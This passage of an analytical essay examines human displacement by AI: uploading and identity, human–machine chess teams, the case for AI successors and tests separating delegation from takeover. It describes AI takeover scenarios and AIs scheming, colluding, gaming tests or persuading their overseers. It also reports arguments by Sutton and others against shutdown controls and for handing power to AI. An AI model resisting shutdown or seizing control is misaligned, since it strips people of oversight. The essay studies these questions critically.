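Schneider suggests testing this with a "chip test", in which doctors would replace tissue involved in consciousness with chips and see whether patients reported losing part of their experience. The test would detect a chip that worked badly. But patients whose chips copied the tissue perfectly would report no change even if they had lost some experience, so the test can't settle the case that Chalmers describes.

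Chalmers argues step by step that Dave remains the same person. Dave is presumably still Dave after the first month, and each later month changes him no more than the first did. If he is the same person from each month to the next, he is the same person after 100 months. One could reply that survival comes in degrees and that the surgeons kill Dave slowly. Chalmers thinks this reply would raise the question of whether the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains is slowly killing all of us.

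Chalmers also gives an argument that a digital copy would not be the same person. Suppose a machine scans Dave without harming him and starts a digital copy. It seems natural to say that the original is Dave and the copy isn't. If so, it is hard to see how destroying the original would have turned the copy into Dave. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement, but he is unsure about scanning that destroys the brain. He also cites a 2009 survey of philosophers on a related case, in which a machine destroys people and rebuilds them elsewhere out of new matter; 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death.

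In a Nautilus excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider's case against merging centres on copying. Her example comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to move his mind into an android. After the scan, he finds that he is still ill and lying in the scanning tube, while the android begins its new life. Both believe they are Jake. Schneider concludes that having Jake's pattern of memories and thought can't be enough to make someone Jake. If survival also requires an unbroken path through space and time, the man in the tube is Jake and the android is an impostor.

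This is a strong objection to scanning, but a much weaker one to gradual replacement, because Dave never leaves his own head and nobody else claims to be him. Schneider separately worries that if a person simply is their brain, gradual replacement will at some point leave too little of it and kill them, perhaps without anybody noticing. Turner and Schneider think nobody can rule this out. They advise people to add devices to a healthy brain without replacing any of it, and want regulators to make sellers disclose the dispute about identity as they would a medical risk.

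The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that identity is what people should care about. Chalmers describes Parfit's view of a case in which surgeons put the two halves of one brain into different bodies, and both halves keep working. The two resulting people can't both be identical to the original, but Parfit held that the original stands in the same relation to each of them, and that this relation is what matters in survival. On this view, Dave should worry more about how much of his mental life continues than about whether the final system is him.

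That is comforting for people who want to merge, but it also weakens their usual reason for wanting to. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who hope to become posthuman want to survive into the future themselves. Following Parfit, it holds that such survival matters only if identity is something beyond a person's mental and physical characteristics. But the case that uploading could work assumes that identity is just a pattern of these characteristics. People could still want to merge for other reasons, such as curing dementia or keeping up with their colleagues.

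### From one person to a species

Humanity raises the same problem of vague boundaries as Dave, but stipulating an answer is much more reasonable in its case. Chalmers compares Dave to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace all its planks over the years. He thinks the question of whether it is still the same ship is partly about words, while the question of whether a person survives goes deeper. A species seems more like the ship, because it has no stream of consciousness that could stop. A committee could therefore decide which descendants to call human without deciding whether anyone lives or dies.

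Copying is also less of a puzzle for a species than for a person, because a species can split into two that both descend from it. Who inherits is still a practical question. In *Mindscan*, Jake's contract gives the android his possessions and legal identity, and the original moves to a colony on the Moon. If only some of humanity uploaded itself, we could call both branches human and still not know which would control the land, the money and the armies.

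A species also doesn't need its members to survive. Everyone who was alive in 1850 is dead, but humans were still the main force shaping the twentieth century. So even if Schneider is right that merging might kill the people who do it, the genealogist can still say that humanity continues through their descendants. Conversely, everyone alive today might survive a very slow upgrade but end up wanting nothing they want now, in which case the aims people have today would no longer affect anything.

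Consent also works differently when merging spans generations. Dave could stop the operations after any month, but a child born in year 60 of the toy century would never have had an entirely biological mind to go back to. That doesn't make merging wrong, since children don't choose their first language either, but the first generation's agreement is weak evidence that later ones agree.

Parfit's conclusion carries over fairly well from one person to many generations. Whether people in year 100 count as human may matter less than how much of what people value has continued. But the links between generations are weaker than the links within one person's life. Dave after 100 months remembers his childhood and still has most of his plans, while a daughter has none of her mother's memories and may reject her plans. Parfit's view gives a reason to look at values, but it doesn't make them easier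 to measure.

### Whether the human part still contributes

In year 80 of the toy century, a fifth of all thinking is still biological, but that fifth might not affect what people do. Chess offers some evidence, because people have long played it in teams with computers.

Between 2005 and 2008, "freestyle" chess tournaments were open to teams of humans and chess programs, known as centaurs. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), centaurs outperformed both the best humans and the best machines playing alone. Their human members reported that they could recognise where they had an advantage over their program, even though it was the stronger player. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the former world champion Garry Kasparov thought managing several engines well could make up for being a weaker player.

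This advantage didn't last. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the human's job had mostly been to choose between programs when they disagreed. For years the engines were so strong that choosing between them was pointless. It became useful again when engines with very different designs appeared, but by then a program was doing it.

Correspondence chess players, who may consult engines, now find it very hard to beat each other. A summary on Slashdot reports that 119 of the 136 games in the 32nd world correspondence championship were draws, and that human error explained some of the others. But a post in the forum thread *Correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (NNUE is a type of neural network used in chess engines) describes a game that the grandmaster Krishnan Sasikiran won with moves the engines had not selected. The high number of draws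 does not prove that players add nothing to their engines, because a player may improve slightly on an excellent engine and still draw against an opponent who has one too.

A better test would compare the team with the engine alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* uses "augmentation" for cases where a person does better with AI than without it, and "synergy" only for teams that also do better than the AI alone. Someone with an implant might be far cleverer than before but no better than the implant alone. That would be augmentation without synergy, and her biological brain would add nothing to her answers.

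Shoresh built chess teams out of Maia, a program that imitates human players, and Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, and found a high potential for synergy in principle. He also trained a network to recognise which partner had the advantage in a position, and it did this better than a chess expert. Human ways of playing may therefore be useful even when a machine is better at deciding when to use them. Similarly, a merged person's biological memories and hunches could be valuable even if her hardware decided when to consult them.

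Chess is a poor guide to the rest of life because its rules fix the goal. Outside chess, the biological fifth might contain people's attachments and tastes, while the hardware worked out how to satisfy them. Such a person would be like the fruit grower who sets the aims for her orchard and lets her adviser handle the frost, except that the adviser would be inside her head. Chess results can't show whether the aims would stay in the biological part.

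Centaurs are also a poor model for Dave. A chess engine does something different from what its human partner would have done, whereas Dave's circuits do exactly what his neurons did. His decisions stay the same when surgeons remove the last of his neurons, but it would be odd to infer that he had stopped contributing years earlier, because his way of thinking is now in the hardware. So the source of the artificial part may matter more than its size. A wholly artificial mind copied from Dave would have more of him in it than a half-artificial mind whose artificial half was trained to a company's own design.

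### When only some people merge

In the toy century, everyone changes at the same speed. But Turner and Schneider warn that only the wealthiest people might be able to afford enhancements, which would create an intellectual gap between rich and poor. The need for surgery would by itself keep numbers low for some time. In The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients*, the chief executive of a Neuralink competitor says that "high-volume" production currently means hundreds of implants a year, is moving towards the low thousands, and could eventually mean tens of thousands. At 50,000 a year, it would take 20 years to reach a million people, or about one person in 8,000.

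Averages would then be very misleading. Suppose 1% of people become emulations and the other 99% stay as they are. The artificial share of humanity is 1% by headcount, as in the first year of the toy century. But if each emulation thinks 1,000 times as fast as a biological person, emulations do 1,000 units of thinking for every 99 that everyone else does, or about 91% of all thinking. If one forecaster counted people and another counted thinking, they could use the same 50% cut-off and still disagree about whether displacement had hardly begun or was nearly complete.

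Emulations could also modify their own minds in ways that biological people can't. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that an uploaded human would be disconnected from humanity and very powerful, because it could think fast and modify its own thinking. Greenblatt would count emulated minds as human, and so would the genealogist if copying a person counted as descent. On that view humans would still be in charge, but the 99% might have as little say as the tenants in the mayor's city.

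Copying would make this worse. If an emulated woman made a million copies of herself and each copy had a vote, she could outvote a large city. If the copies had to share one vote, they could reasonably complain that most of them had no say, because they would no longer agree with one another after a few years of separate lives.

People who hadn't merged could feel a lot of pressure to do so. Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink, has recommended "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence" to keep people from becoming obsolete. Turner and Schneider also imagine employers, schools or governments requiring implants, and companies cutting off people's access to them. Someone who merged only to keep her job would have agreed to it, but not very freely. How easily she could reverse her decision would depend on how she had merged. She could switch off an interface and go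 back to thinking as she did before, but she couldn't recover brain tissue that surgeons had replaced.

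## When people choose AI successors

A successor is an AI, or a being descended from humans, that takes over resources and decisions that once belonged to humans, and a chosen successor is one that those humans knowingly appointed. People who merge with machines may never hand anything over, because there is nobody else to receive it. But if a group of old, childless islanders signs everything over to an AI, the handover happens on a particular day, with witnesses and a list of property. Their AI is a chosen successor, and it would still be one if they gave it much less freedom, or much more.

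### Agents, trustees and heirs

The islanders could make the AI their agent, which acts for them and which they can dismiss. If it ran the harbour badly, they could replace it within a week. They could instead make it a trustee, which owns the harbour but has to follow their instructions, such as keeping it open to fishing boats, even when no islanders are left to check. Or they could make it their heir, which is free to set its own aims. It could then turn the harbour into a seal sanctuary if it came to care more about seals than boats.

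If the AI is the islanders' agent, they still decide what happens, provided they really could dismiss it. If it is their heir, AI has displaced them, though with their permission. A trustee falls somewhere in between, depending on how much its instructions leave it to decide.

An AI can also move from one of these roles to another without any formal agreement. The AI that planned a city began as the council's agent, but stopped being one in practice when the council could no longer manage without it. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes handing over decisions, when AI has the real authority, from handing over trust, when AI could take control if it chose to. He compares handing over decisions to the position of a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but studying the vizier is the better way to predict whether the kingdom will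 invade its neighbour.

A commenter found it unclear what counts as handing over trust. If all of a country's workers acted together, they could seize the shareholders' property, yet it would be odd to say that the shareholders had handed the workers their trust. Similarly, people might be able to dismiss any one of a thousand AI systems but not all of them at once. Whether they had a thousand agents or one trustee would depend on how likely the systems were to act together.

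Some researchers want AI to act as a temporary trustee. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, the aim is for AIs to deal with the risks from powerful AI while humans keep control of longer-run questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) gives the AIs similarly modest goals, such as ending the period of acute danger, preventing coups and protecting people from superhuman persuasion. It recommends keeping human institutions in the meantime, because the AIs might later hand decisions back. A commenter replied that institutions could formally survive while the people in them forgot how to govern, since people don't learn to make plans by reviewing someone else's.

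### Counting successors as human

Greenblatt counts chosen successors as human. If everyone happily moved into digital bodies, few forecasters would want to record this as humans losing power to AI. Under his rule, they can reserve that description for cases where people lost something they wanted to keep.

But the rule also obscures who holds power. Imagine identical AIs running two islands, Eastholm and Westholm. The people of Eastholm appointed theirs, while the AI on Westholm seized power the night before its people were going to appoint it. Both populations have since died out, and the AIs still run the islands. By Greenblatt's rule, humans still run Eastholm and AI runs Westholm, although a visitor could find no difference between them. The rule makes whether a ruler counts as human depend on how it gained power rather than on what it is. It would be clearer to report that AI runs both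 islands and that only Eastholm's people agreed to it.

The rule also treats an AI that faithfully acts for people the same as one free to pursue its own aims, as long as people chose it, and it doesn't specify how many people must choose. Greenblatt himself noticed another gap, and told Rosenberg that AI control should also count as takeover if the appointed AIs were so misaligned that the people who appointed them would come to regret it.

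### The case for succession

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. He expected people to live off the machines' work for a while. The machines would then make their own way, as grown children do, and humanity would fade out. He thought little would have to be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

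Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, expressed a related view at a birthday party in 2015. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled him calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The same article quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says that few people hold such beliefs but those who do are in positions of great influence.

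Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025, thinks AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year that no organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and that people don't agree on how to run the world. He expects researchers to eventually work out how intelligence works and not to stop at the human level. Over time, he argues, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

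Even if Sutton is right about all of this, it doesn't follow that succession would be good, and he accepts that it could go badly. He welcomes it for separate reasons. People can have children without understanding how minds work, but they could design AIs that they did understand, and those AIs could design others. He considers this one of the great transitions in the history of the universe. He also thinks that humanity's record is poor and that most people have never had much influence over states or nuclear weapons. He says it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers.

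Patel accepted the prediction but doubted that kinship was much comfort. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

Sutton also objects to controlling AIs. In a remark quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button that turned their child off for doing the wrong thing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. This is a serious objection to mistreating AI systems if they have interests of their own, but people can treat them well without making them their successors.

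The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks the purpose of AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. His podcast series, which includes *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, explores which intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Faggella calls permanent human rule the "eternal hominid kingdom" and regards it as a fantasy. He most values "potentia", roughly the range of powers by which living things survive and act, and thinks these powers could grow far beyond anything humans have.

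Leaving the future to a successor because it scores highly on one such quality is risky, since maximizing a single quality may sacrifice everything else. By one standard mathematical measure of complexity, for example, nothing is more complex than random noise. Faggella's word is less precise, so it is harder to refute but also harder to use in choosing between two candidates.

### Shiller's argument

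The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) makes the most careful case for succession. He assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, love and a sense of humour. He also assumes that human failings such as cruelty, arbitrary prejudice and the decay of old age will be fairly easy to leave out.

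He then asks what people owe to future generations. Most of us think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate, even if doing so changed who was later born, so that no particular person ended up worse off. Shiller argues that no clear line separates this duty not to make the future worse from a reason to make it better. In his view, if we can greatly improve the lives of future beings with a comparatively small sacrifice, we should, whoever those beings turn out to be.

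Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial beings could use them to live better lives than humans do. Shiller concludes that we should arrange our own extinction and leave them the planet. He suggests that each generation could have fewer children than the one before, and he rules out force and mass suicide. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He doesn't want to stop anyone from having children, and leaves open whether replacing ourselves is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing".

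He answers several objections. If some hardship makes life meaningful, designers could give artificial beings the right amount, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had that amount. Medicine might improve humans instead, but starting from scratch is probably easier than repairing bodies that evolved for survival. If variety matters, artificial beings could vary more than humans do, and a few small human communities could remain.

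Shiller accepts that readers may respond to the argument by rejecting one of its assumptions. An obvious one to reject is that replacement would do living people little harm. Many people see a point in their work partly because others will carry it on. A woman compiling a dictionary of her grandmother's language may think it pointless if nobody will speak the language in a century. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher uses a similar thought to argue for building artificial beings, since our lives could mean more if human-like lives continued after our deaths. That is a good reason to want artificial offspring, but it applies equally if they live alongside human children.

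### Letting AIs decide what is right

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, bases the case for AI successors more on how well they would make decisions than on how well they would live. The pseudonymous blogger expects future AIs to be wiser, kinder and faster than people. Nearly all past societies committed terrible moral errors, such as slavery, without recognising them, and ours probably does too. AIs that kept examining their own values might find our errors and correct them. Bentham's Bulldog wants these AIs to be full successors, free to follow moral arguments to conclusions that people reject.

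On this view, AI advisers wouldn't be enough, because people tend to ignore moral advice they find inconvenient. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over AI to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But as with the human–computer chess teams, the comparison works only if everyone has already agreed on what counts as winning.

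Bentham's Bulldog responds to the objection that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that nearly all future beings with feelings are likely to be digital, and that continued human rule would disenfranchise them. This reply is strong if those beings will exist whatever we do, but it is a much weaker reason to create them, since a being that never exists can't be disenfranchised.

### When an unaligned AI would be good enough

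People could choose an AI successor whose values differ from their own. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would still be good successors. He counts an AI as one if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, the future under the successor must be worth at least 90% as much as the future with an aligned AI.

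Christiano separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an AI deserves kind treatment, and whether its aims would lead to a good future. A conscious AI that could suffer from mistreatment might still fill the galaxy with something worthless if people let it.

He thinks some unaligned AIs would pass, and defends this with a thought experiment he admits is wildly impractical. In it, researchers simulate a planet on which intelligent beings evolve, and hand them our world shortly before they reach our level of technology. These beings would have evolved much as we did, so it is hard to say why their flourishing should matter less than ours. If every civilisation did the same, each would give up its own world and receive another. Selfish civilisations could cheat by accepting a new world and keeping the old one, so researchers would first test whether the simulated beings were willing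 to make the same trade.

Christiano guessed, with very little confidence, that successors of this general kind could recover about a quarter of the value that people would lose by building unaligned AI. He still strongly preferred an aligned AI because it would let people keep thinking before they did anything irreversible.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people rate such AIs poorly because they picture a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips. If that picture is wrong, unaligned AIs could be better successors than most people assume, but this doesn't help anyone recognise a good successor. Christiano also warned that companies will be able to build AIs that seem sympathetic, and that people who doubted those AIs might then look like monsters.

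### Attachment, consciousness and mistakes

Shiller compares attachment to humanity with prejudice in favour of one's own sex or race. The comparison fits someone who would let an artificial being suffer because it wasn't human, but it fits less well when someone wants humanity to continue. A father who refuses to exchange his daughter for a happier child acts out of love for her. He isn't prejudiced against the other child, and he doesn't need to show that his daughter is better.

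This defence works best for people who are alive now and those they will know. Someone may feel no closer to humans living ten thousand years from now than to AIs, and that isn't obviously a mistake. But other people do care about distant descendants, which gives them a reason not to let someone else end the human line on their behalf.

Uncertainty about consciousness is a problem even for readers with no such attachment. Shiller thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious. In a toy example, an island can support either 1,000 people with a well-being of 6 each or 5,000 artificial beings with a well-being of 9 each. Replacing the people raises total well-being from 6,000 to 45,000 if the artificial beings are conscious, but lowers it to zero if they aren't. Someone who only wanted the highest expected total would replace the people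 once the chance of consciousness passed about 13%, even with a risk of nearly 87% that nobody on the island would ever feel anything again.

Waiting may be better. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the artificial beings are conscious, the island will stay habitable for 10,000 years, and a century of research would settle the question. Replacing the people now gives an expected 22,500 units of well-being a year. Waiting, and then replacing them only if the artificial beings are conscious, gives about 25,300. The delay sacrifices little well-being compared with what is gained by removing the risk of an island with no conscious inhabitants. Waiting loses its advantage if research can't settle the question, or if someone else would take the island in the meantime.

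The same reasoning applies to mistakes about an AI's values. Bentham's Bulldog denies that keeping humans in charge is clearly the safer way to wait, since humans have also locked in harmful institutions for a very long time. They have, but humans who keep power can still hand it over later, while those who give it to a superintelligent heir can get it back only if the heir agrees. Bentham's Bulldog partly accepts this and recommends that any early handover include a legal process for reversing it. But that process wouldn't protect people from an AI that ignored the law, which is when they would need it most.

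### One company chooses for everyone

Suppose a company has built the most capable AI in the world. After testing it for three years, the directors believe it would govern better than any human. They vote seven to two to let it use the company's computers, money and robots to put itself beyond anyone's control. Five years later, it runs the affairs of every country.

Whether this was an AI takeover depends on which humans count. The seven directors gave the AI this power knowingly and willingly, so they have chosen a successor, but for nearly everyone else the result is the same as if the AI had escaped from the company on its own.

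The directors ran a company and had no right to give away other people's say over their countries, just as a man can't leave his neighbour's house to his nephew. Even if the AI governs superbly, it is the directors' chosen successor rather than humanity's.

A state that held a referendum would have a better claim. If 60% of its citizens voted for an AI heir, the majority would have made the choice itself. But the losing voters couldn't reverse the result at a later election, and it would also permanently bind foreigners who couldn't vote and children not yet born. Requiring everyone's agreement wouldn't work either, because one person in eight billion could block the plan, and staying with human rule also decides something for future generations. The islanders' choice is easier to defend because they are few, they all agree and they have no children.

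It would help if people who refused could keep running their own affairs. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans could keep the solar system while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe, which most people care very little about. Humans would then be largely disenfranchised, as in Bales's scenario of a divided galaxy, though many might not mind. Their share would be safe only as long as the AIs kept to the agreement.

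To stop a single company from choosing for everyone, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that governments hand over power only if the leading companies' AIs all agree on the plan, with independent investigators checking for collusion. That would protect people against an AI that secretly served its maker, but it wouldn't show that the public agreed.

### What the choosers know

People choosing AI successors also need to know what those AIs are like. Bentham's Bulldog sets demanding conditions for handing most critical decisions to AIs. There must be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. They must also be good at moral philosophy, stable in their preferences but open to good arguments, far more intelligent than people, and successful in lower-stakes work such as running a company.

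A good record in a smaller job is limited evidence of how the AI will behave once nobody can dismiss it, because it knew in that job that its owners could. Skill at moral philosophy is also hard to judge. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers, but also expects a good AI to hold some views that people don't. If the AI recommended something that appalled all nine directors, they would have to decide whether it understood the question better than they did or was badly wrong. They have to rely on human judgement to choose the AI, even though they are appointing it because they don't trust human judgement on such questions.

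Much of what the directors know may come from the AI itself. If a solicitor drafts a will that leaves her the client's house, people will suspect her of influencing the client, even if she deserves the house. An AI that advises on its own appointment is in a similar position, and in experiments AI has already out-persuaded champion debaters. The directors could ask independent experts and competing AI systems to make the case against the appointment.

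### Whether anyone could refuse

Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that succession is inevitable. People can accept something they couldn't have prevented, as many accept growing old, but accepting it doesn't show that they chose it.

Competition could put people who refuse AI successors at a severe disadvantage. According to a commenter, *Varieties of Doom* claims that unmodified humans can't compete, which leaves a choice between strange AIs and strangely altered humans. Kokotajlo imagines an arms race on the brink of world war, in which leaders put AIs in charge of research, diplomacy and military strategy because every other option looks worse.

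A toy example shows how this could happen even if nobody wants it. Two rival states each decide whether to hand power to an AI. If both stay under human control, each gets an outcome worth 10. If both hand over power, each gets 6. If only one does, it dominates its rival and gets 12, while the rival gets 2. Each state does better by handing over power, regardless of what its rival does, so both do and get 6, although each would have got 10 if both had stayed under human control.

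Both governments made a choice, and it may have been sensible given the situation. Aristotle discussed a similar case, in which sailors throw their cargo overboard to survive a storm. They do it deliberately, but that doesn't mean they wanted to be rid of the cargo. Similarly, a handover under competitive pressure is weak evidence that people wanted an AI successor.

An agreement that both states could trust would remove the pressure. Kokotajlo points out that AIs might be better than humans at keeping such agreements, and *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs could negotiate a slowdown that human leaders had wanted but failed to achieve. The states would then be trusting AIs with a limited role to avoid handing over everything. If the AIs were appointed only to inspect data centres and report violations, they would be trustees with a narrow job, which is easier to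 justify than making them successors.

### How successors' values could change

Even a well-chosen successor may not keep the values people chose it for. An heir that reflects on morality is supposed to change its mind. A trustee's values might change unintentionally, because it has to build newer systems and may not pass on its aims perfectly. Competition could also favour the AIs keenest to expand, even if their makers had cared more about kindness. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that harmful values could spread from one AI to another, and that AIs that noticed this happening might hand power back before they adopted those values themselves.

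The speed of succession matters a great deal. Suppose a new AI takes over every month and keeps 99% of its predecessor's aims. After ten years, about 30% of the original aims are left. If each human generation lasted 25 years and kept only 80% of its parents' aims, it would take about 135 years to lose as much. Nobody can measure values this precisely, but the example shows how AI successors could drift further than people in the same time, even if each successor changed much less.

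An AI's values could also drift much less than people's. Software can copy itself exactly, so a successor could preserve its values, along with any mistakes in them, for millions of years. Bentham's Bulldog finds this prospect frightening and asks readers to imagine the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society. A successor that could change its values, however, might abandon ours. A trustee that had to consult living people could avoid both problems for as long as there were people able to correct it.

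Defenders of succession often answer worries about value drift by pointing to children. Sutton says children will always develop values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents. Few parents would want the power to prevent this, and Bentham's Bulldog adds that most people would oppose keeping today's values fixed forever. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks every change in values is a loss.

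But parents have reasons to be confident in their children that don't apply to AI. A child feels pain, gets hungry and needs friends, so her values start out much like her parents', and no company designed her to earn money. Christiano thinks it is as accurate to compare AIs to companies as to children, and pictures an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit. Children also take over slowly. A woman of thirty shares the world with people of sixty who can argue with her, vote against her or refuse to lend her money, and she can't copy herself to outvote them.

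Patel uses the comparison more cautiously. Parents don't plan their children's careers in detail, but they do try to raise them to be honest and refuse to do harm, and he thinks designers should do the same for AI. That seems reasonable for an AI that will work alongside people, but less reassuring for one that will inherit everything from them, because when parents fail, other people can usually limit the damage.

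Parents also have to hand over eventually because they die. The islanders are in that position, and if they don't choose a successor, the harbour will silt up. Humanity as a whole has no such deadline, because new people keep being born.

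## Tests for telling delegation from displacement

AI runs both Eastholm and Westholm, but only Eastholm's people appointed theirs, so knowing who is in charge is not enough to tell delegation from displacement. Greenblatt proposed several tests in his comments on the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues, and researchers who study human control of AI have expressed related ideas mathematically.

### Capability and energy use

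One of Greenblatt's questions was when AIs would be as far ahead of present-day humans as those humans are of field mice. He counted AIs as able to do something if all of them working together could in principle do it, ignoring any checks that people had deliberately placed on them. Because the comparison is with present-day humans, people who enhanced themselves later wouldn't change the standard.

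No scale scores both people and mice, so a panel of judges would have to decide when the gap was wide enough. They might look for feats as far beyond human understanding as a railway is beyond a mouse's. Testers could examine AI systems one at a time, but they would have to estimate what all of them could do together.

Checks on an AI are a large part of what separates delegation from takeover, and the test leaves them out, though that makes sense for measuring ability. Suppose the military AI obeys because three governments can each cut off its electricity. The test would not distinguish it from an AI that has escaped. The test could also miss displacement by fairly modest systems, since the AI that sets every finance ministry's budget might be only slightly better than a good treasury official. It works best as a warning, because AIs with such a large lead could probably take over if nothing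 held them back.

Greenblatt also asked when a civilisation that wanted vast amounts of energy would harness more than a hundredth of the Sun's yearly output. That is roughly 200 billion times what humanity uses now, and engineers could measure it fairly easily. It indicates how advanced technology is, and so gives a rough idea of how powerful AI has become, since people are unlikely to build anything on that scale without it. But it can't show who decides what the energy is for, because the answer would be the same whether humans owned the solar collectors and AI ran them on their orders, or AI had killed everyone and built the collectors for itself.

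### Who holds the resources

Rosenberg thought AI's control of resources and power was the main thing to define carefully, and Greenblatt agreed. In one of Greenblatt's scenarios, AIs gain control of an AI company, form a partnership with a powerful country and gradually take control of that country too. They take part in trade and diplomacy, and never find it worthwhile to kill large numbers of people. Statisticians might be able to date this takeover by tracking who controls the land, factories and computers, but not by counting deaths.

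Statisticians measuring how many resources AIs control would first have to decide what control means. An AI that sets ministries' budgets owns nothing but directs trillions. An AI fund manager may hold billions that its clients can withdraw tomorrow. It would be more accurate to count only what an AI could use against the wishes of the people it works for, but then the statisticians would need to know who could overrule whom before they started counting.

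The share also depends on the total. Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output. If humans kept that and AIs captured the rest, AIs would have more than 99.9999999% of the Sun's energy, although humans would have lost nothing they had ever used. Conversely, humans could own 90% of the world's wealth and still be helpless if AIs controlled all the weapons.

### The power to kill or torture

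Greenblatt suggested checking whether AIs had taken control by asking whether they could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. This test covers some strange scenarios in which counting survivors or resources might mislead. In one, AIs keep people alive in order to gloat over them. In another, they kill nearly everyone, preserve fewer than a million people by freezing them, and later decide to give humanity a moderate amount of resources. The survivors might then be comfortable, but only because the AIs chose to make them so.

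Investigators can't run the experiment, but they could list the weapons, water plants and drug factories that AI systems operate, and check whether a person could intervene in time at each one. They would also need to define "easily", because an AI that runs a hospital's drug pumps could kill several patients before anyone noticed without ruling the country.

The bigger difficulty is that a loyal AI could have this power too. Anyone who accepts Pettit's account of domination will think that matters, but having the power doesn't show who is shaping events. For decades, a few governments have been able to kill hundreds of millions of people with nuclear weapons, but they have not decided most of what happens in the world.

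### A park, a road or a mine

A toy example separates two easily confused questions. A town owns an empty field, and its residents want either a park or a road there. An AI controls all the diggers, and nobody could stop it. The AI either serves the residents or pursues its own aim of digging a mine.

| | Residents want a park | Residents want a road |
|---|---|---|
| AI serves the residents | Park | Road |
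| AI wants a mine | Mine | Mine |

If the residents had wanted a road instead of a park, an AI that serves them would have turned the field into a road, while an AI that aims to dig a mine would have dug it either way. Asking what would have happened if people had wanted something else therefore separates delegation from takeover, as does comparing fruit growers with different aims.

One test is whether the outcome would change if the AI had wanted something different. It would in both cases, because an AI that serves the residents could have dug a mine, and an AI that wants a mine could have built the park. By this test, the residents are at the AI's mercy whether or not it serves them. Greenblatt's question about killing and torture is a test of this kind, because it concerns what would happen if the AIs wanted different things.

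Imagining a change in the residents' wishes is useful for judging whether they still shape their town, while imagining a change in the AI's aims is useful for deciding whether to give it the diggers in the first place. When the AI is loyal, the outcome depends on both sides. The residents choose between the park and the road, and their choice counts because the AI respects it.

An AI might also happen to want a park. Residents who wanted one might be delighted to get it, but they would have got it even if they hadn't wanted it. The changed-wish test would reveal their lack of influence, but a satisfaction survey would not. Oberman makes the same distinction when he requires a measure of power to track whether someone can change outcomes, rather than how good the available outcomes are.

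A safeguard would alter the result of changing the AI's aim. If the council could cut off the diggers' fuel before work began, an AI aiming to build a mine could prevent the park but couldn't build the mine, so the worst outcome would be an empty field. The residents would still depend on the AI, though much less than before.

Elections can show roughly how an AI's plans for a town would change if the residents wanted something different. If a party that wants roads replaces one that wants parks and the plans stay the same, the residents have reason to worry that the AI isn't acting on their wishes. Engineers could also give copies of the AI different instructions and compare what they do, although an AI that recognised the test might obey only during it.

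### Whether the AI would still obey

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give a simple test of whether someone really controls an AI, based on what would happen if she changed her mind. They credit the idea to Alex Turner, who called it non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive if, for each goal in some set of goals a person might have, she would do at least as well with the AI running as with it shut down.

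In the town, shutting the AI down leaves an empty field. The loyal AI is non-obstructive because residents get whichever they want, a park or a road. The AI that always builds a park is obstructive if residents who want a road would rather have the empty field than a park. But if they like a park slightly better than the empty field, the AI is non-obstructive, even though their wish for a road has no effect. Leaving people no worse off than if the AI were switched off is therefore a weaker requirement than responding to what they want.

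Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can influence whether a user asks it to stop, and it can then obey or ignore her. They define three conditions for her to have proper control over shutting it down.

- Obedience means that it shuts down whenever she asks.
- Vigilance means that she asks whenever, given what she knows, stopping it would be better for her than letting it continue.
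- Caution means that she can expect to be no worse off than some neutral level if it shuts down.

They prove that an AI is not expected to harm its user if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that she is vigilant. They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, as long as the user doesn't become less vigilant when she changes her mind.

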